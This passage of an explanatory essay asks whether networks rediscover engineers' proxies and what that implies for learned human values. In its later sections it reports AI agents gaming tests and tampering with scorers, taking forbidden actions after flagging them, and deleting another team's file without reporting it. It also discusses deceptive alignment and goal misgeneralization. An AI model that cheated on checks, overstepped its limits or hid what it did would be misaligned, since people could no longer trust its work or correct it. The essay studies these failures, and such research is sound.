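(observed similarity − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the similarity is below the threshold. Most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were close neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

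*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison had changed both the scale and the use of distances. The measure of neighbours was local and ignored distances, while the measures of overall structure depended on them. The team therefore joined all the items in each model by the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that both models shared, without comparing their lengths. By this measure, which covers the whole structure, more capable models did converge. When the team also required the distances to agree, the convergence weakened both locally and across the whole structure.

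Models seem to converge more on which things are related than on how strongly they are related. This could help explain why a ranking network treats related words as partial matches. It gives less reason to expect agreement on quantities such as piece values or the coefficient in a turbulence formula.

The hypothesis also concerns similarity between networks, not between networks and engineers. The Go programs shared an error that no hand-written rule had. The hypothesis also has little bearing on the scores that models calculate from their representations. Reward models, for example, differ in how they treat length, and some newer ones have reversed the older preference.

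### Does limited computation force the same shortcuts?

A third theory is that limits on computation lead engineers and networks to much the same shortcut, so the two should match less closely as a network gains capacity. Two rows of the table fit this theory well. The learned optimizer received only one weight's gradient at a time and found momentum. In chess, the fitted piece values changed when the rules did, and networks that take in the whole board can go beyond those values.

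The theory works less well when the target is a human judgement. A larger ranking network was about as easy to fool with pasted queries as a smaller one. Size also did not explain which language models refused harmless requests. In turbulence, more candidate terms did not remove the instability without a new criterion.

Tight limits on computation don't always lead to a single shortcut, since the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition both fit inside a one-layer network. Limited computation also can't fully explain the blind spot in Go, because it persisted despite an enormous amount of search, and people can avoid it with very little search.

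### The selection problem

All three theories are meant to explain matches, but nobody knows how common matches are. Researchers usually start with a rule they already know. The team that studied the ranking network chose BM25 because it is famous. McGrath and colleagues trained their probes to find concepts defined by Stockfish's programmers or by themselves, so the probes could not find any others. They also used a method that needs no predefined concepts and found several interpretable patterns, but people still had to decide which patterns made sense.

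Schut and colleagues likewise complain that research on the inside of networks mostly covers what humans and machines both know. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined their types of arithmetic rule by patterns people can recognise.

Matches are also easier to publish, since a failed probe is hard to interpret. Suppose networks match a known rule on 100 of 1,000 problems, and researchers publish 80% of the matches but only 5% of the other results. Readers would see 80 matches and 45 mismatches, an apparent match rate of 64% when the true rate is 10%.

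Studies of modular addition show how much a few examples can mislead. Earlier studies had described only networks that arrange the numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with varied settings and found that, by a strict definition, only 34% of the one-layer networks used circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. They did not work out how the others add.

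The eight cases in the table have the same bias, since each drew attention because of a known or suspected resemblance. They show that rediscovery and shared flaws can happen, but not how often.

### What an unbiased estimate would need

A fair estimate of the rate of rediscovery would start with the problems instead of the matches. Researchers could take every hand-written rule in a large compiler, for example, or every approximation in an engineering handbook, and draw a random sample before training anything. They would then need to do the following:

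1. Train several kinds of network on each problem from many random starts, without the rule, its outputs or any text about it, and report every run.
2. Decide in advance what counts as a match, including how much detail has to agree.
3. Compare the network with rival rules of similar accuracy, including some that no engineer uses, on inputs where the rules disagree.
4. Test by intervention whether the network depends on the quantities in the rule.
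5. Run the same tests on networks deliberately built to follow the rule, to learn how often the tests miss a real match.
6. Count networks that nobody can explain as a separate group, instead of leaving them out.

Researchers have done something like the fifth step before, when they fitted tiny networks to simulated agents as well as to people's choices. The first step is harder for language models because they may reproduce the rule from their training data.

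The sample would also have to be fairly large. If four of eight randomly chosen problems produced a match, the true rate could plausibly lie between 16% and 84%. With 30 matches in 100 problems, the range would narrow to 21–40%.

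## What the cases predict about learned human values

Nobody has yet drawn such a random sample, so a forecast about human values has to start from the cases that exist. The argument for using them has four steps:

1. Engineers have already approximated what people value with things a computer can measure. They used ratings as a proxy for a good answer, time spent on a site for usefulness, length for the quality of an essay, banned words for harm, and passed tests for working software.
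2. Developers train networks on the same measurements, or on labels from people who respond to similar cues.
3. Networks face limits like the engineers', so the same shortcuts pay off.
4. The engineers' list is therefore a first guess at the proxies that networks will learn, and the known faults of those proxies are a first guess at the networks' errors.

The claim about engineers is well documented, though their list includes only things that someone wanted to measure and was able to. The claim about training holds for much current practice. A coding agent is often rewarded for passing the kind of tests an engineer would run, and a reward model learns from people's approval. But language models also train on a vast amount of writing about what people care about, and hand-coded formulas had no similar source of information.

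The claim about similar limits is the weakest. Ellis Page's essay grader could count commas but could not follow an argument, whereas a current language model can follow one. A network's size also explained little about which flaws it had when the target was a human judgement.

A weaker version of the argument doesn't need that claim. If a proxy and the real goal earn the same score on every training example, training cannot separate them, however large the network is. But many other proxies may fit the examples equally well, and this version doesn't explain why a network would learn the one engineers chose. The evidence that networks often do comes from eight cases that people noticed because the networks' approximations resembled the engineers', so the argument supports at most a first guess.

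### Three accounts of what networks learn about values

*Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) gives a reason why a network might learn the intended concept instead of a proxy. Networks trained only to predict data often contain a neuron or a direction that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information about a tree that is relevant to things far away and drops the rest, such as the positions of its molecules. Any system that can't track every molecule benefits from the same summary.

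Wentworth estimated a 70% chance that many kinds of systems trained for prediction would end up with a similarly simple representation of human values. In a later comment, Wentworth applied the 70% figure to the things people care about and was less sure about values themselves.

A network can represent human values without having them as its goal, so developers still have to train it on data about what people want. Wentworth accepted that such data is always a proxy. The hope is that the network can fit noisy data most easily by using the model of human values it already has. For this to work, the data must be good enough to point to human values but too poor for the network to learn how the labellers really decide. Wentworth warned that such data may not exist, and put the chance of success for the whole path at about 10%.

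On this account, a close match between what a network learns and an engineer's proxy is a bad sign, because the network may have learned the proxy even though a better concept was available. The account also implies that more labels of the same kind could do harm, by giving the network enough information to model the labellers' habits.

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that a nearly complete set of human values could still lead to a worthless future. One example is a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, and so replays a single ideal experience forever. Another is a mind that pursues the feeling of discovery or friendship without any real discoveries or friends. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would make the future worthless, but not that this is true of every value.

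If this is right, a network that matches people on most dimensions is not very reassuring. The engineers' list is also a poor guide to the omissions that matter, because engineers have never had to measure boredom, in Yudkowsky's sense, to grade an essay or filter a message. There is a small parallel in turbulence, where the gradient model matched the stress almost perfectly but missed all of the energy transfer.

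In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) looks for a general argument behind these examples and considers "extremal Goodhart" the best candidate. Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes less reliable when people aim for it. In the extremal version, a slightly wrong goal agrees with the right one among ordinary options, but not among the options far beyond them that a powerful optimizer searches.

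An imperfect correlation between a score and true value isn't enough to make true value collapse when we search for high scores. If both follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.7, the highest-scoring of 10 options has a true value 1.1 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 is 2.3 above it, so searching harder still helps. True value collapses only if the relation itself changes among extreme options, as it did when Les Perelman's program produced meaningless essays full of rare words. Carlsmith says that defenders of the argument need to explain much better when and why this happens.

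Carlsmith also cites Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of small difference, and adds that people differ from one another too. Some of Carlsmith's friends, for example, see nothing wrong with endless repetition of an ideal experience. If every small difference in values were disastrous, most people's values would be disastrous by everyone else's standards. Carlsmith thinks many people would do far better than that, which suggests that some differences are tolerable.

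Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider networks that themselves search for actions that score well by some internal goal. Training rewards the behaviour and never checks the goal, so a network can do well with the wrong one. Their main illustrations are cleaning robots:

| Kind of false match | The robot's goal | Why it cleans in training | What goes wrong in use |
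|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect | To sweep dusty floors as often as possible | Sweeping leaves the floor clean | It scatters the dust and sweeps again |
| Instrumental | To collect dust in its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest source | It vacuums the soil from a potted plant |
| Suboptimality | To reduce the amount of stuff in existence | It wrongly predicts that cleaning destroys dirt | It learns otherwise and stops cleaning |

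The side-effect and instrumental robots are both examples of proxy alignment. Hubinger and colleagues also describe approximate alignment, in which the network has nearly the right goal but cannot represent it exactly.

Their explanation of why proxies arise is the closest of the three to the engineering cases. They describe a proxy as a calculation done in advance. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers the odds of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip that reasoning. Chess programmers did the same kind of calculation when they gave a rook five points. The account therefore predicts matches wherever reasoning from the true goal takes a lot of computation. Larger networks should have less approximate alignment, but greater size would not fix a proxy that the training examples don't distinguish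 from the goal.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish between having a goal and having a model of it. A sufficiently capable network might represent what its trainers want, pursue something else, and behave well in training only to avoid being modified. They call this deceptive alignment. An engineer's formula can't do anything equivalent, so no one could have predicted deceptive alignment from the engineers' list.

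### Four predictions that evidence could refute

| Prediction about learned values | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Most learned proxies will be softened versions of known ones. | Researchers write down the known proxies, search for a model's errors without using the list, and find that most errors match nothing on it. |
| Learned proxies will look accurate on stored data and fail under optimization. | When developers train a model hard against the score, careful independent judges find that quality keeps rising along with it. |
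| Changing what is measured will help more than adding data. | Ten times as many labels of the same kind remove a bias as well as a new measurement does. |
| A model will often represent the right answer and act on a cruder rule. | Where models err, probes rarely find the right answer, or strengthening it does not change what the model does. |

The cases give each prediction some support. The ranking network counted related words as partial matches, a softened form of word matching. Reward models that did well on stored comparisons still pushed language models to write longer answers. The equation search stopped at the unstable formula until researchers also scored energy transfer. Leela's middle layers often contained a correct chess move that its last layers overrode.

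These cases helped suggest the predictions, so they can't serve as independent tests of them. Experiments with agents in simple games and current coding agents provide better tests, though researchers did not design those experiments for this purpose.

### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to use them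 for a different goal. The reward was correct throughout, but the training levels never separated getting the coin from going right.

Engineers who wrote bots for a similar game, Super Mario Bros., relied on the same rule. Robin Baumgarten's bot won an early contest by simulating possible moves. Contest co-organiser Julian Togelius explained in Business Insider's *Watch a simple bot destroy 'Super Mario Bros'* that the bot constantly planned the best way to reach the right end of the screen. *STAR-RT* (2017) mentions a purely rule-based bot that scored about 75% as much as the best planning bots and ran more than 100 times faster. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) removed its learning agent's option of moving left because the goal was always to the right.

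The hand-coded bots had a similar flaw. According to *The Mario AI championship*, none of the competing programs could handle levels with dead ends, where a player has to turn back and try another path. A rule that equates success with moving right fails there, and also when a coin is behind the player. The comparison is loose because dead ends also test planning, and the finish in Mario really is on the right.

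Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, compared a trained agent with a hand-coded baseline that always moved right and jumped at random. They trained the agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and tested it on 50,000 with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, and the baseline collected it in 55.5%. The researchers think the agent may have done better only because it avoided monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

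This agent fits the prediction of a softened proxy because it followed the engineers' rule while adapting to obstacles. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than expected for an agent that could not see it, so the agents may also have kept a slight preference for the coin.

The experiments also show that the prediction about measurement needs a correction. The reward in CoinRun already measured the right thing, so nobody could have improved it. More levels of the same kind would not have helped either, because the two goals had earned the same reward across 100,000 of them. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents became far more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough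 for an agent to find them anywhere.

More data can therefore help a great deal if it separates the proxy from the goal, but the amount needed varies. Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze kept using location as a proxy until the cheese could appear in quite a large part of the maze during training.

CoinRun counts against the prediction that the right answer will often be present but unused. Each agent had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value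 the coin. But these were small networks trained on a single game, and a language model has far more opportunity to learn what people want.

Two other games show that some proxies are easier to predict than others. In one, an agent earned its reward by opening chests, and during training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests. An engineer could have foreseen this, because keys are an obvious subgoal and collecting them gives more frequent feedback. In the other, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. A list of the proxies engineers use would not have helped anyone predict whether it would follow colour or shape.

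### Agents that satisfy the test without doing the task

Coding agents offer a more practical test, because developers often use passed tests as a proxy for working software. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This damaged the other team's work, and the agent did not report the deletion.

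The results for 20 models differed widely. The table shows some of these results, including figures for Claude and Grok from the news site InternetUA (2026).

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
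| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

One model in the table cheats almost 80 times as often as another, which rules out the strong claim that training on tests inevitably produces an agent that cheats, at least on these tasks. The developer alone doesn't determine the rate, since three of Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. It is still plausible that training on tests pushes every model towards cheating and that developers counter this to very different degrees. No model in the table reached zero, and an agent with a rate of 0.8% would cheat about eight times in 1,000 similar runs.

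The rates do not show what the successful developers did. They may have written better tests, penalised cheating directly, or added examples of honest failure. Each explanation has different implications for the prediction about measurement, so the spread in rates neither supports nor refutes it. Developers probably did not train on the test items, because Gray Swan keeps them private.

A single rate also doesn't show how much a flaw depends on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Among those that had seen an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated.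 If a flaw can become this much more common after one example, a low rate in isolated tests may not hold in a large team of agents.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% when passes obtained by cheating did not count. This fits the prediction that a proxy looks better than it is once a capable system aims for it. An explicit list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating meant failure reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed by cheating, however, and four cheated more under some instructions than without them. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure.

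Some models that cheat seem to represent the right rule but act on another. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns that certain actions were prohibited and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions, so testing this explanation would need a causal intervention. AISI used another language model to detect cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds because that model can miss cases.

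### Errors that no engineer has listed

In most of the engineering cases, researchers could find out that a rule was wrong, for example when a chess program lost or a bad turbulence formula made a simulation diverge. Human values have no agreed ground truth to test a rule against. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's version of this point, which is that events contradict the predictions of a wrong belief, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training cases and is wrong elsewhere.

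People's own preferences may not be a safe standard either. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one, and that it isn't obvious what developers should use instead. If so, researchers may not recognise an error in a model's learned values because they hold the same mistaken values themselves.

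The worst errors may also be ones that no engineer has thought of, like KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones. User complaints about AI agents also suggest this. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* sorts 3,607 user reports into overlapping categories. The categories closest to the engineers' list (sycophancy, reward hacking, faked metrics and tampering with tests) together cover at most 19% of the reports, while "overeagerness" covers 43.4% and "other misalignment" covers 43.1%.

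These figures are weaker evidence against the forecast than they appear. They come from what users noticed and chose to post, and people notice a deleted folder more readily than flattery. A language model assigned the categories, which describe what an agent did but not why. An agent that does more than its user asked may have learned that finished tasks earn rewards, in which case its overeagerness comes from a familiar proxy. Still, someone who watched only for the known proxies would have missed most of what these users complained about.

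People can often agree that a particular answer is wrong without agreeing on a theory of value. Few would defend an assistant that endorses a false statement because the user believes it, or an agent that deletes another team's files. Researchers can use known proxies to decide where to look for such cases first. These proxies may also give early warning of errors that nobody has listed. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to develop more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

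Researchers can also look for proxies without naming them in advance. Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom worked at the company Aligned AI, tried this on CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm. It compared the training levels with images from 50 new levels, for which it received no rewards, and produced two possible goals that fitted the training data, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. With the right choice, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% before. Without a human choice, an agent that pursued the average of both goals collected it in 65.4%.

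The person in this experiment only had to recognise the goal, not define it. That is much easier than writing down human values, but it works only if the right goal is among the options and the person can identify it. The search for KataGo's blind spot had a similar advantage, because the rules of Go determine whether an attacker has won. A search for errors in a model of human values has no such test, so people have to judge each suspected error, and they will agree least about the unfamiliar ones.
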